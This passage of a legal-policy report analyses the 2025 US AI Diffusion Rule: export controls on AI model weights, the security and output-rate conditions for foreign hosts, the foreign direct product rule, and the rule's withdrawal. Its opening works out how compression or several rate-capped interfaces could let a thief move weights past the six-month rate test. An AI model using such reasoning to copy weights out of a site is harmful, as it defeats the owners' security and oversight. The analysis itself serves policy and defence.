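A commercial chatbot would easily exceed this rate. At roughly four bytes per token, 127 kilobytes a second is about 32,000 tokens a second, enough for only about 320 users receiving 100 tokens a second each. But a chatbot already works through a narrow API, so the test would have had more effect on the tools engineers use to run a site, such as remote command lines, monitoring systems and backup links. A command line lets its user do almost anything, including copy files, but it needs only a few kilobytes a second. A host could have kept one by capping its data rate well below the critical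 rate.

The critical rate falls with the size of the file:

| Weights | File size | Rate that moves the file in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 127 kilobytes a second |
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 63 kilobytes a second |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 32 kilobytes a second |
| 100 billion parameters, two bytes each | 200 gigabytes | 13 kilobytes a second |

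Paragraph 15 does not specify whether the host should assume that a thief will compress the weights first. A thief who quantized the 2-terabyte file to half a byte per parameter could take it through an interface capped just below 127 kilobytes a second in about six and a half weeks. The test also applies to each interface separately, so ten interfaces that each allow 0.9 megabits a second would all pass, but an intruder who controlled all ten could take the uncompressed file in three weeks.

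BIS gave no reason for choosing six months. One possible justification is that a leading model loses much of its value as better ones appear, so a thief who needs that long to copy it ends up with a less valuable model. A slow leak also gives the host more time to detect it through the continuous monitoring of the output rate that paragraph 15 required.

### Additional duties of validated end users

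A host that accepted validated status to buy chips also had to follow the rest of the supplement. Paragraph 8 allowed it to store 4E091 weights at a site in a listed country. Elsewhere, except in Macau and Country Group D:5, it could use a site that a company from a listed country owned or operated, if the site met the requirements of the three security paragraphs. A company from an unlisted country could therefore obtain national status and fill a data centre with American chips, but still be unable to keep controlled weights there on its own account.

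Paragraph 7 barred a validated end user from training a 4E091 model, even in part, outside the listed countries without BIS authorisation, so it could not split a training run between Texas and Brazil. It could fine-tune an existing 4E091 model outside those countries, using up to 25 percent of the operations that went into the original. For a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be 5 × 10^25, enough to train a conventional 400-billion-parameter model on about 21 trillion more tokens. That would cover almost any adaptation for a local language or industry, though a developer that relied heavily on reinforcement learning might reach the limit.

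According to BIS's copy of the supplement, validated end users could still sell API access to models and rent out chips for running them, and BIS would restrict these services only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

Under paragraph 11, the host had to monitor its own compliance, notify BIS if it failed any requirement, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits of its records and buildings. BIS could revoke the status of a host that refused. An AIA host that was not a validated end user had not agreed to such audits, so BIS would have depended largely on the annual attestation for these sites.

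### Cloud providers that train models for foreign customers

A foreign company could also try to obtain controlled weights by renting American chips and training its own model. Suppose an Emirati developer's California subsidiary trains a model on a cloud provider's servers in Texas. The provider does not export the finished weights merely by delivering them to the subsidiary inside the United States, but the subsidiary needs a licence to send them to Abu Dhabi.

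BIS dealt with this case through Red Flag 28, one of the warning signs in its "know your customer" guidance to exporters. It applied to anyone who provided computing services to help train a 4E091 model for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the listed countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one.

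A red flag does not forbid the transaction, but a provider that ignores one cannot easily plead ignorance later, because the EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. BIS warned that such a provider might have aided and abetted the customer's violation. Paragraph 7 also required a provider with validated status to get BIS authorisation before renting out computing power to train such a model for such a customer, even on servers in the United States.

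### Encrypted copies

The 2025 rule left one significant way to store weights abroad without meeting any of these terms. It did not amend § 734.18 of the EAR, which exempts end-to-end encrypted technology and software, and BIS had classified weights as technology. Even an Emirati host could therefore have held an encrypted backup without a licence and without meeting AIA's security conditions, as long as it never had the key.

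Validated end users may have had less freedom than other companies to store encrypted weights. Paragraph 8 restricts where they can "store or transfer" weights and makes no exception for encryption. An Emirati company with validated status might have broken its agreement with BIS by storing an encrypted file that any other Emirati company could store legally.

Some newer chips, including Nvidia's H200, offer a partial solution for hosts that run the model. They support confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until they reach protected hardware whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Because the host never holds a key, a developer could argue that it had sent the weights only to itself. But § 734.18 exempts sending, taking and storing encrypted technology, whereas running a model in a foreign country requires decrypting it there. BIS did not address in the 2025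 rule whether the exemption would still apply, and few exporters would have risked a penalty by relying on it.

### Three hosts

One example is a French company that wants to run an American developer's model at its own site near Paris. It satisfies AIA's conditions on ownership and location, so the developer can send the weights without a licence once the site complies with the security paragraphs. Even if the company holds SecNumCloud, the French government's security qualification for cloud services, it still needs an assessor that FedRAMP recognises, because the supplement accepts no foreign equivalent. Paragraph 14 also requires procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, but the company cannot lawfully stop French police who have a warrant from seizing them.

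AIA also covers a later reexport from the French company to a German one, on the same conditions. A transfer to an Emirati-owned company needs a licence, even if that company is in the next building, and BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial.

An American company's data centre in São Paulo also qualifies for AIA. Brazil is not a listed country, but the site's ultimate parent is based in one, and Brazil is outside Country Group D:5. The company can serve Brazilian customers from the site through an API, but it cannot give a copy of the weights to a Brazilian bank that wants to run the model on its own servers, however good the bank's security is.

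The American company needs a licence if the site fails to meet the security paragraphs. If it runs the site through a Brazilian subsidiary headquartered in São Paulo, the subsidiary faces a presumption of denial on the wording of § 742.6(b)(14), despite its American parent, because Brazil is not a listed country. The presumption does not apply if the parent runs the site directly.

American ownership still matters for chip exports to Brazil. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips there, but according to Morrison Foerster, it excludes transactions with qualifying companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is American, provided the exporter reports the transactions.

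An Emirati-owned site in the United Arab Emirates cannot use AIA. Even with the same security as the French site, it would need a licence, and BIS would presume denial. National validated status would not change this, because paragraph 8 does not let the company store controlled weights at a site it both owns and operates in the UAE.

The company could still make money from the model by renting out its building. AIA's ownership condition applies to the company that obtains the weights, and paragraph 8 allows a site that a company from a listed country operates but does not own. An American operator could therefore rent the Emirati building, keep the weights there on its own dedicated machines and sell access to local customers, provided that the building and everyone with unescorted access to it met the requirements in the security paragraphs.

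### Was the security worth the burden?

BIS expected the whole rule, including the controls on chips, to add 800 submissions. At its estimate of 29.6 minutes for an ordinary submission, that comes to only about 400 hours of paperwork. The estimate did not include the cost of guards, building work, dedicated storage, annual assessments or legal advice. In January 2025 the law firm Gibson Dunn told companies to start developing the procedures they would need to win licences or qualify for exceptions.

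These costs would have fallen unevenly. The largest American cloud companies already sold FedRAMP High services to federal agencies and could have extended the same practices to sites abroad. A medium-sized French or Japanese host might have had to build them from scratch, under a programme designed for suppliers to the US government. AIA formally treated both alike but would probably have strengthened the American companies' lead.

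Much of the required security was still worth having. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommended keeping copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, hardening the interfaces to them and watching for insider threats. Paragraphs 15 and 18 would have made versions of these measures compulsory. The report also recommended confidential computing, which paragraph 15 does not mention. A site that took all these measures and passed its FedRAMP assessment could still lose its weights to a capable foreign intelligence service.

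FedRAMP High is only partly suited to model weights. Paragraph 14 gave the availability of the weights the same top rating as their secrecy, which for a federal system means keeping backups at a second site. That requirement suits hospital records or air traffic data better than model weights, because every backup of the weights gives a thief another target, and a day's outage at a foreign host does not endanger American security. The output limits in paragraph 15 seem more worthwhile, because they slow any theft over the network, whoever carries it out, and most of the work is reviewing and configuring equipment the host already has.

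Ownership is a cruder safeguard. BIS can penalise an American parent, and it trusted the listed governments to prevent diversion by their own companies. An owner based elsewhere controls the site's staff and may have to obey a government that BIS trusts less. But local police have the same power over an American-owned site in Abu Dhabi as over an Emirati-owned one, and the Emirati owner could not qualify for AIA through better security. A new rule could let such a host qualify through inspections and confidential computing, though BIS would then have to verify far more than where a company is based.

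The conditions also did not protect most copies inside the United States. Keeping weights in Virginia is not an export, so a developer that was not a validated end user could protect them there however it chose. A thief facing a well-guarded site in São Paulo could have targeted the developer's copy in Virginia instead.

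## How did the rule claim weights trained outside the United States?

An American developer's unpublished weights are of US origin, so they stay subject to the EAR wherever the file goes, even if it is stolen. Weights that a French company trains in France are not, so BIS added a foreign direct product rule, § 734.9(l), to control them. The rule treated weights as a product of the chips used to train them.

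When BIS deleted 4E091 in November 2026, American developers' weights became EAR99 items again but stayed subject to the EAR. Section 734.9(l) applies only to items in 4E091, so it no longer covers anything.

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that weights produced with the help of US technology pose the same danger wherever developers train them. It also wrote that training a model with more than 10^26 operations requires advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips produced directly with US technology. Its power over the chips therefore gave it a way to control the models.

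### The data centre as a factory

Foreign direct product rules usually concern factories. Under § 734.9 as it stood before the 2025 rule (BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*), a foreign-made item can be subject to the EAR because the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of specified technology or software. In a chip factory, that component might be an etching machine designed in California.

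Section 734.9(l) applies the same idea one stage later, with the chip as the machine and the weights as its product. As BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets it out, foreign-trained weights were subject to the EAR if they met all these conditions:

- The weights fell under 4E091, which covered unpublished weights trained with 10^26 or more operations.
- A "complete plant or 'major component' of a plant" outside the United States produced them.
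- That plant or component was itself subject to the EAR, wherever its manufacturer had made it.
- It also fell under one of nine listed ECCNs for advanced chips and the computers that contain them.
- The weights were "destined to any location worldwide", which excludes nowhere.

BIS explained that chips, servers and other electronic equipment in the listed categories would count as major components of a plant. The rule therefore treats a data centre as the plant and training as production.

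The EAR defines a major component as equipment essential to production. This is easy to apply to a data centre that runs entirely on listed chips. But BIS set no minimum share for listed chips. A developer that does 80 percent of its training on unlisted chips and the rest on listed ones could argue that the listed chips were not essential, because it could have finished later without them.

The list also left out some American-designed chips. ECCN 3A090 covers chips by total processing performance and by performance density (performance relative to the chip's area). Its lower tier begins at a performance of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market after the October 2023 controls, falls just outside that tier, with a performance of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. A developer running about 215,000 H20s at 40 percent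 of peak speed could reach 10^26 operations in three months. Section 734.9(l) would not cover the resulting weights, even though an American company designed the chips.

The chip rule in § 734.9(h) applies only if someone has "knowledge" of where the chip is going. Section 734.9(l) has no such condition, so a company that received a French model could have held an item subject to the EAR without knowing it. Section 734.9(l) also cites the licence review policy for chips, § 742.6(b)(10), instead of the one for weights, § 742.6(b)(14), in what looks like a drafting error. BIS's explanation makes clear that it meant to apply the policy for weights.

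### Why the claim depends on the chip rule

Section 734.9(l) applies only if the chips are subject to the EAR. A chip made in Arizona is, because it is of US origin. A chip made in Taiwan must be covered on another ground, usually § 734.9(h), the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

Before 2025, § 734.9(h) applied mainly to chips going to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and the United Arab Emirates. It excluded countries that were also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer partners. A chip going from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi was therefore subject to the EAR, but the same chip going to Paris might not have been. The 2025 rule replaced the country groups with the word "worldwide".

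The expansion of § 734.9(h) was necessary for § 734.9(l) to cover most allied developers. If the Taiwanese-made chips in a Paris data centre are not subject to the EAR, the data centre has no listed component subject to the EAR, and the claim over the weights fails. Under the older scope of § 734.9(h), the United States could have claimed a model trained on such chips in Abu Dhabi but not an identical one trained in Paris or São Paulo.

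According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 rule removed most of the 2025 rule but kept the worldwide scope of § 734.9(h) instead of restoring the older scope. The firm calls this a major development. BIS did rescind the worldwide licence requirement for chips, but a chip can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence to go to France, and § 734.9(l) depends only on whether the chip is subject to the EAR. BIS could therefore revive the claim over French weights by restoring 4E091 and § 734.9(l) together, without changing the chip rules.

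BIS had its own reason to keep the wider scope. Its new end-use control restricts chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are. BIS can stop a Taiwanese-made chip from going to such a data centre in Norway only if the chip is subject to the EAR when it is shipped there. BIS will probably keep the worldwide scope as long as it keeps that control.

Older chips are a more doubtful case. Suppose a French company bought its chips from Taiwan in 2023, when § 734.9(h) did not extend to France. The phrase "destined to any location worldwide" fits a chip in transit better than one that has been in a rack for two years. The Semiconductor Industry Association nevertheless read the 2025 rule broadly, complaining in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the controls applied to servers already in use around the world. BIS never settled whether the rule covered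 weights trained on such older chips, and the question will matter less as developers replace them.

### Fine-tuned and quantised copies

Without a further provision, a foreign developer might have escaped § 734.9(l) by training a model on listed chips, fine-tuning it briefly on unlisted ones, and arguing that the unlisted chips had produced the final version.

Under a note to § 734.9(l), foreign-produced items in 4E091 include those further trained or modified through "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". BIS explained that doing this work on unlisted equipment would not change whether the weights were subject to the EAR. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, interprets the note the same way.

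The note matters most for quantisation, because it takes so little computation that anyone can do it. Rounding a trillion weights takes a few trillion operations, about a ten-trillionth of the 4E091 threshold, and an ordinary computer can do it. If quantising a model created a new, uncontrolled item, every foreign host could have removed its copy from the controls in an afternoon.

Distillation is harder to fit under the note because it produces a new model with its own weights. The counting rules of 4E091 could add the teacher model's training operations to the student's total, which might bring the student within the entry. But § 734.9(l) also requires a listed chip to have produced the student. If a company trained the student entirely on unlisted chips, BIS would have to argue that generating the teacher's answers on listed chips was part of producing the student. Neither the note nor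 BIS's explanation covers this case.

### Four cases

Suppose a Paris laboratory with no American staff, investors or data trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, using about 65,000 Taiwanese-made Nvidia H200s for three months. Under the 2025 rule, the chips were subject to the EAR, and so were the weights. The laboratory could keep the weights at its own site in Paris with whatever security it liked, because storing them there is not an export, reexport or transfer.

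If the laboratory had copied the weights to its own data centre in Frankfurt, the transfer would have been a reexport. License Exception AIA allowed this, but the Frankfurt site would have had to meet the American security conditions once they took effect. To sell a copy to a Brazilian bank, the laboratory would have needed a licence from BIS, which would normally have refused it.

A Chinese laboratory that trains on smuggled H200s would have been in a worse position. Smuggled chips remain subject to the EAR, and even the older scope of § 734.9(h) covered chips going to China. The laboratory would have needed a licence to send the weights to a data centre in Malaysia or to another organisation in China, though it would have been very unlikely to apply for one. The rule's claim would have mattered more to the Malaysian data centre, which probably depends on American chips and would have been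 accepting a controlled file. If the laboratory had published its weights, as several Chinese developers do, the rule would no longer have covered them, even though the chips were smuggled.

Whether the rule covered weights that a Chinese laboratory trained on Chinese chips depended on how the manufacturer made the chips. ECCN 3A090 classifies chips by performance, not nationality, so a fast enough Chinese chip falls under it. Such a chip is subject to the EAR if the factory's essential equipment is the direct product of listed US technology or software, and Chinese factories have bought a lot of this equipment.

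BIS has been willing to presume this link. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* describes guidance for another foreign direct product rule, which covers shipments to certain companies on the Entity List. The guidance lets exporters presume that at least one US tool helped to make any chip inside a listed item. The firm reads this as a claim of jurisdiction over every chip in the world that fits the listed categories. In May 2025 BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating US export controls, because US technology or equipment had probably been used to make them. On that reasoning, § 734.9(l) would have covered models trained on Ascend chips too. A laboratory could avoid the rule only by using chips designed and made without any of the listed US technology, software or equipment.

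In the last case, a foreign host quantises an American developer's weights without training anything. BIS would not need § 734.9(l), because it could treat the smaller file as the same US-origin item in another format. If the host argued that it had made a new foreign item, BIS could turn to the rule on US content, because nearly all of the file's value comes from the American weights, well above the 25 percent limit for most destinations. Under the 2025 rule, those weights counted as controlled content everywhere because they needed a licence for every destination. Now that they are EAR99, the content rule would help BIS only for the few destinations where EAR99 items need a licence, so BIS would have to rely mainly on US origin.

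The note on altered copies helps BIS less in this last case, because it refers to modified items that were "foreign-produced" and the American weights were not. A new rule could avoid the argument by stating that a modified copy keeps the origin of the weights it was made from.

| Case | Subject to the EAR under the 2025 rule? | With the pre-2025 scope of § 734.9(h) |
|---|---|---|
| French laboratory, Taiwanese-made chips in Paris | Yes | No, unless the chips are covered on another ground |
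| Chinese laboratory, smuggled chips in China | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese laboratory, Chinese chips in China | Yes, if listed US technology, software or equipment helped to make them | The same |
| Foreign host that quantises American weights | Yes, as US-origin weights | Yes |

The older scope would have excluded the French laboratory and still covered the Chinese ones. It might have missed a Chinese company that trained in Malaysia, which was in none of the three country groups. BIS could cover such a company by basing the control on where it is headquartered. Since November 2023, BIS has required licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, even when they operate elsewhere. It confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied after the withdrawal of the 2025 rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements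 Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### Precedent and statute

BIS had used foreign direct product rules for decades, and by 2025 they were among its strongest tools. In 2020 it applied one to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate paid $300 million to settle charges that it had sold drives covered by the same rule to Huawei. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) moved the Huawei rule and the others into § 734.9 to make clear that they determine whether a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR.

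Later that year, BIS added the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. In December 2024, a month before the 2025 rule, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* created more such rules to limit China's ability to make advanced chips.

ECRA gives BIS a broad basis for such rules. It directs the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether by American or foreign persons. "Items" include software and technology as well as physical goods. The statute does not define how strong an item's link to the United States must be. Congress accepted the general method in April 2024, when it passed a law applying a foreign direct product rule to goods for Iran.

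None of this proves that Congress meant to include AI models trained abroad. A lawyer for a foreign developer could reply that "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" must exclude something, and that it would exclude very little in modern industry if any American tool in an item's distant past were enough. The Iran law could also help the developer, because in it Congress itself decided where one of these rules should apply.

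No court has ruled on § 734.9(l), and a challenge would have been difficult to bring because ECRA exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for court review of agency decisions. A company that faced a penalty could still argue that the weights were never within US jurisdiction. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

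### Are weights the product of a plant?

The word "plant" suggests a place that manufactures goods, which is an awkward fit for a data centre that may be used to train a model one month and forecast the weather the next. BIS also describes weights inconsistently. It calls AI models "software programs" in its explanation of the 2025 rule, classifies their weights as technology in the ECCN, and treats the weights as the output of a plant in § 734.9(l).

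The best reply comes from § 734.9(h), which lists technology for developing or producing advanced chips among the foreign-made items it treats as the product of a plant. BIS had therefore already accepted that a plant can produce information. The EAR's definition of a direct product also includes "processes and services", which are no more tangible than weights. In economic terms, a training cluster is comparable to a factory because it turns data and electricity into a valuable file that would not exist without the chips.

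But nothing in this reasoning limits it to model weights. The same chips can produce a drug design, an animated film or a bank's risk model, and on BIS's theory each would be the product of a plant under US control. Section 734.9(l) left them out only because 4E091 was the only entry BIS had listed. A later administration could add other entries without changing the theory.

BIS's treatment of cloud computing appears to conflict with the rule's claim over weights trained abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, recounts that BIS took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. A Japanese cloud company could therefore rent its chips to a customer in Brazil without exporting anything, yet the weights the customer trained on them became subject to the EAR.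 BIS could answer that TSMC also sells a service, manufacturing chips that other companies design, and those chips are still subject to the EAR. The two positions are compatible, but a customer who had read only the cloud guidance could easily have missed that the EAR covered its weights.

### How far can the link to US technology stretch?

In the simplest foreign direct product rule, someone uses American technology to make an item, and the item is subject to the EAR. Adding a plant puts one more stage between the technology and the item. Section 734.9(l) can add another:

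1. An American company develops the technology for an etching machine.
2. A chip factory in Taiwan uses the machine to make an AI chip.
3. A laboratory in France uses the chip to train a model.

The machine is a direct product of US technology. The chip is the product of a plant that contains the machine, so it is subject to the EAR under § 734.9(h). The weights are the product of a second plant. Section 734.9(l) dropped the requirement that this plant's own equipment be a direct product of US technology and required only that the chip be subject to the EAR and on the list, so it went beyond the principle in the opening sentence of § 734.9.

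This may be untidy, but BIS wrote that opening sentence and can change it. The passage of ECRA that gives the President power over foreign items does not contain the word "direct". BIS had also loosened the required link before. According to ArentFox Schiff, the December 2024 rule for companies on the Entity List can cover an item merely because it contains a chip made with a specified kind of tool.

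The American contribution can also be small. The French laboratory designed the model, gathered the data and paid for the electricity, and the etching machine was one of hundreds in the factory that made its chips. But few chipmakers can do without American equipment or design software, which gives BIS its practical power over advanced chips. The argument for US jurisdiction is much stronger when an American company designed the chip than when the only American connection is a machine on the production line. A narrower version of § 734.9(l) could require the chip itself to be the direct product of US technology or software. That would probably still cover most models trained on Nvidia chips, and it would be easier to defend.

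### The effect on allied companies

Section 734.9(l) is hardest to justify in its effect on companies in friendly countries. BIS wrote that a licence "is not necessarily required" just because weights are subject to the EAR, but this offered little reassurance for weights classified under 4E091, because their licence requirement covered every destination.

The AIA licence exception eased the burden on a French or Japanese developer, which could share its weights with other companies from listed countries. An Indian developer could not use the exception. If it trained a model in Bangalore on Taiwanese-made chips, it would have needed a US licence to run that model on its own server in Singapore. BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial, because neither India nor Singapore was a listed country.

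ECRA can be cited both for and against the 2025 rule's claim. To support the rule, BIS quoted a passage that calls for controls focused on "core technologies" that could seriously threaten national security, and the 10^26 threshold was an attempt at that focus. But the same passage also says the United States should coordinate its controls with other countries and describes multilateral controls as the most effective, whereas Section 734.9(l) was unilateral. The United States had also acted unilaterally in 1982, when it barred European companies from selling the Soviet Union pipeline equipment that they had made with American technology. Allied governments objected, and the United States withdrew the ban within five months.

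BIS could pursue much the same aim by attaching conditions to the chips instead. The 2025 rule already included one such condition: under AIA, foreign buyers of advanced chips had to promise not to rent them to companies from unlisted countries for training controlled models. BIS could require a similar promise about the weights a buyer trains for itself. This condition would apply only to chips sold after BIS introduced it, but the buyer would have agreed to it in advance.

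## Why was the rule withdrawn, and what remains of it?

BIS withdrew the 2025 rule mainly because of how it would have affected chip sales. Model weights were a small part of the dispute, and BIS dropped the control on them without saying whether it thought the control was a mistake.

### The objections

The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) described the rule as dividing the world into three tiers. Listed countries had the freest access to advanced chips, while Macau and Country Group D:5 had almost none. Each of the more than 120 countries in between could import about 790 million units of total processing performance between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Small orders did not count toward this quota, and validated end users had separate allowances. An American cloud company with universal validated status had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing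 power in listed countries, and at least half in the United States.

Nvidia objected as soon as BIS released the rule, saying that officials had drafted it in secret and that it would weaken the American lead it was supposed to protect. Oracle, which sells cloud computing, had already predicted that the rule would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80 percent and give that business to Chinese companies. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that customers in countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel would turn to China if they could not count on American supply. He wanted the administration to drop the caps and keep the security standards.

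All three companies stood to lose sales, but their main argument still deserves an answer. A quota restrains a buyer only while there is no good substitute for the product. If Chinese chips improved enough, the quotas would have driven customers away from American companies without limiting anyone's computing power.

Governments objected to how the rule ranked countries. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were listed countries, and on the day the rule was released, the European Commission protested that it restricted some member states and their companies. A Polish cloud company would have faced limits that a German competitor would not, although both operate in the EU's single market.

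In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, Gayed (2026) extends the criticism to the control on model weights, which he calls central planning and thinks drove allied governments towards other hardware suppliers. The quotas are a likelier cause, but the control on weights did give foreign developers some incentive to switch suppliers, because they could avoid its coverage of foreign-trained models by using chips made without US technology.

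### The defence

The Biden administration replied that the rule would hardly affect most buyers. An order of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's quota. Officials also allowed four months before the main compliance date, which gave the next administration time to change the rule.

Anthropic, whose own models the Commerce Department would restrict the following year, was the rule's most prominent supporter among AI developers. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the company urged the administration to keep the rule and strengthen it. It argued that computing power was China's main bottleneck, and cited the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who had called the embargo on advanced chips his company's biggest constraint. It also cited an Epoch AI analysis, which found that since late 2021 American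 laboratories had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese ones about threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows by about two thirds every year.

Anthropic feared that without the rule China would stockpile chips through third countries. It also wanted new data centres built in the United States, and pointed out that the American share of world semiconductor production had fallen from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. OpenAI took a middle position in March 2025, proposing to keep three tiers but admit many more countries to the top one.

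The growth figures support the controls on chip sales to China, in force since 2022, more strongly than they support quotas for Brazil or Poland. The value of those quotas depended on how many chips were reaching Chinese developers through such countries, which nobody knew. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. A worldwide licensing system was a heavy response to smuggling at the low end of that range, but the high end was enough chips for several frontier training runs.

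### How much of the argument concerned weights?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had received 67 public comments on the rule in docket BIS-2025-0001 by mid-May. The prominent ones were mainly about chips. Anthropic led with smuggling and China's lack of computing power, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained about controls on servers already in use. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* focused more on models, starting from the premise that countries able to access the most advanced models and deploy them widely could gain a significant strategic edge.

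Some of the clearest interest in weights came from Congress. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that supported the rule, the House committee on China wrote to BIS before the rule came out to ask for firm limits on access to chips and model weights for any country that hosts a Chinese military base or other military assets of China.

The imbalance arose because chip quotas threatened sales worth billions of dollars, whereas the leading American developers earned their money by selling access to models and rarely gave anyone a copy. When they did put weights abroad, they usually used data centres owned by American cloud companies, which could use License Exception AIA.

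This made the control on weights less burdensome than the quotas. The control also covered a danger that chip controls cannot address, which is that a foreign army could run a copied model on a few servers. The complaint that drew the most attention was about quotas, which the control on weights did not have.

The complaint about second-class partners did apply to 4E091, the control on model weights, since BIS presumed denial of licenses for a Polish host and not for a German one. But BIS could have kept that control while removing the quotas and lengthening the list of trusted countries.

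### The announcement of May 2025

According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, BIS criticized the rule in early May 2025 as "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. BIS made the formal announcement on May 13, arguing that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. It told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a notice formally rescinding it, with a replacement to follow at some point.

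President Trump landed in Riyadh the same day, and during the tour his administration announced plans for large sales of American chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rule would have held both countries to quotas. The administration evidently preferred to negotiate with each government separately.

The announcement did not mention weights. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* counted the control on them among the parts that BIS was rescinding, but BIS did not indicate whether the promised replacement would include a new weight control. The stated reasons don't settle the question either, because an official could accept all of them as criticisms of the chip quotas and still want a licence requirement for the most capable models.

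### The policy statement on training

BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. One warned about Huawei's Ascend chips, and another listed warning signs of diversion. The third, *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dealt with training models for companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5.

It warned that three activities might require a licence if the party involved knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence:

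- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train a model for such a company;
- turning chips that a provider already has over to that purpose, which BIS treats as an in-country transfer;
- helping with the training as a "U.S. person", for instance as an American engineer employed by a foreign data centre.

BIS based the statement on end-use controls already in the EAR, so the statement needed no new regulation and did not depend on the rule BIS was abandoning. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such a model, even if the company had broken no rule. For a data centre in Malaysia that depends on American chips, that threat could matter more than a fine.

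The knowledge condition makes the statement narrow, because a Chinese company that wants to train a chatbot does not normally tell its cloud provider about any military customers. BIS forbids providers from deliberately avoiding such knowledge ("self-blinding"), but they can rent out chips for training that appears purely commercial. The statement also regulates only the chips and the help. If the Malaysian provider trained the model lawfully, the statement would not stop the customer from downloading the finished weights to Shanghai.

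### Eighteen months on the books

Because a press release cannot repeal a regulation, the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 19, 2026. For 18 months, exporters had a legal duty that the responsible agency had publicly promised not to enforce.

The government's plans for replacing the rule were vague. BIS's entry in the federal regulatory agenda, as Chemical Facility Security News quotes it, proposed to rescind "portions" of the rule and write a more streamlined framework for deploying American AI abroad. Exporters could not tell from this whether the control on weights would be rescinded.

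Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked GAO whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress can then reject the rule by joint resolution, which the President can veto.

In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decided on May 12, GAO agreed with the Commerce Department that the planned rescission was not yet final, since the department had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. The department also argued that its order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was a matter of internal discretion, but GAO found that the order applied to every exporter, left nothing more to decide and suspended duties that the regulations still imposed. The department had told GAO that the policy would have a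 "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO therefore concluded that the order was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

Senator Warren had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) six days later. The decision confirmed that the 2025 rule was still law, but it had little practical effect because GAO cannot compel an agency to enforce a regulation and President Trump was unlikely to sign a resolution against his own policy.

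The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of chips and weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A violation could also complicate later dealings in the same items, since General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing in an item while knowing of an export violation connected with it.

Suppose an American developer had sent a copy of a 4E091 model to an Indian cloud company in September 2025. The transfer still formally required a licence, and BIS would have reviewed any application with a presumption of denial. The government could bring a case until September 2030, well into the next presidential term. A prosecutor would have trouble persuading a court to punish a company for relying on a public promise not to enforce the rule, and the later removal of the requirement would make the case even less attractive. But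 removing the requirement does not automatically erase earlier violations, and the Indian company would have had no more certainty than the developer.

The same developer took less risk by using an American cloud company's site in Dublin, because AIA covered the transfer. But from January 15, 2026, AIA also required the site to meet the rule's security conditions. Few operators are likely to have paid for guards, assessors and dedicated storage to meet a requirement that BIS had disowned, so many transfers that were lawful in 2025 may have become technical violations in 2026.

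### An accidental gap for Chinese companies abroad

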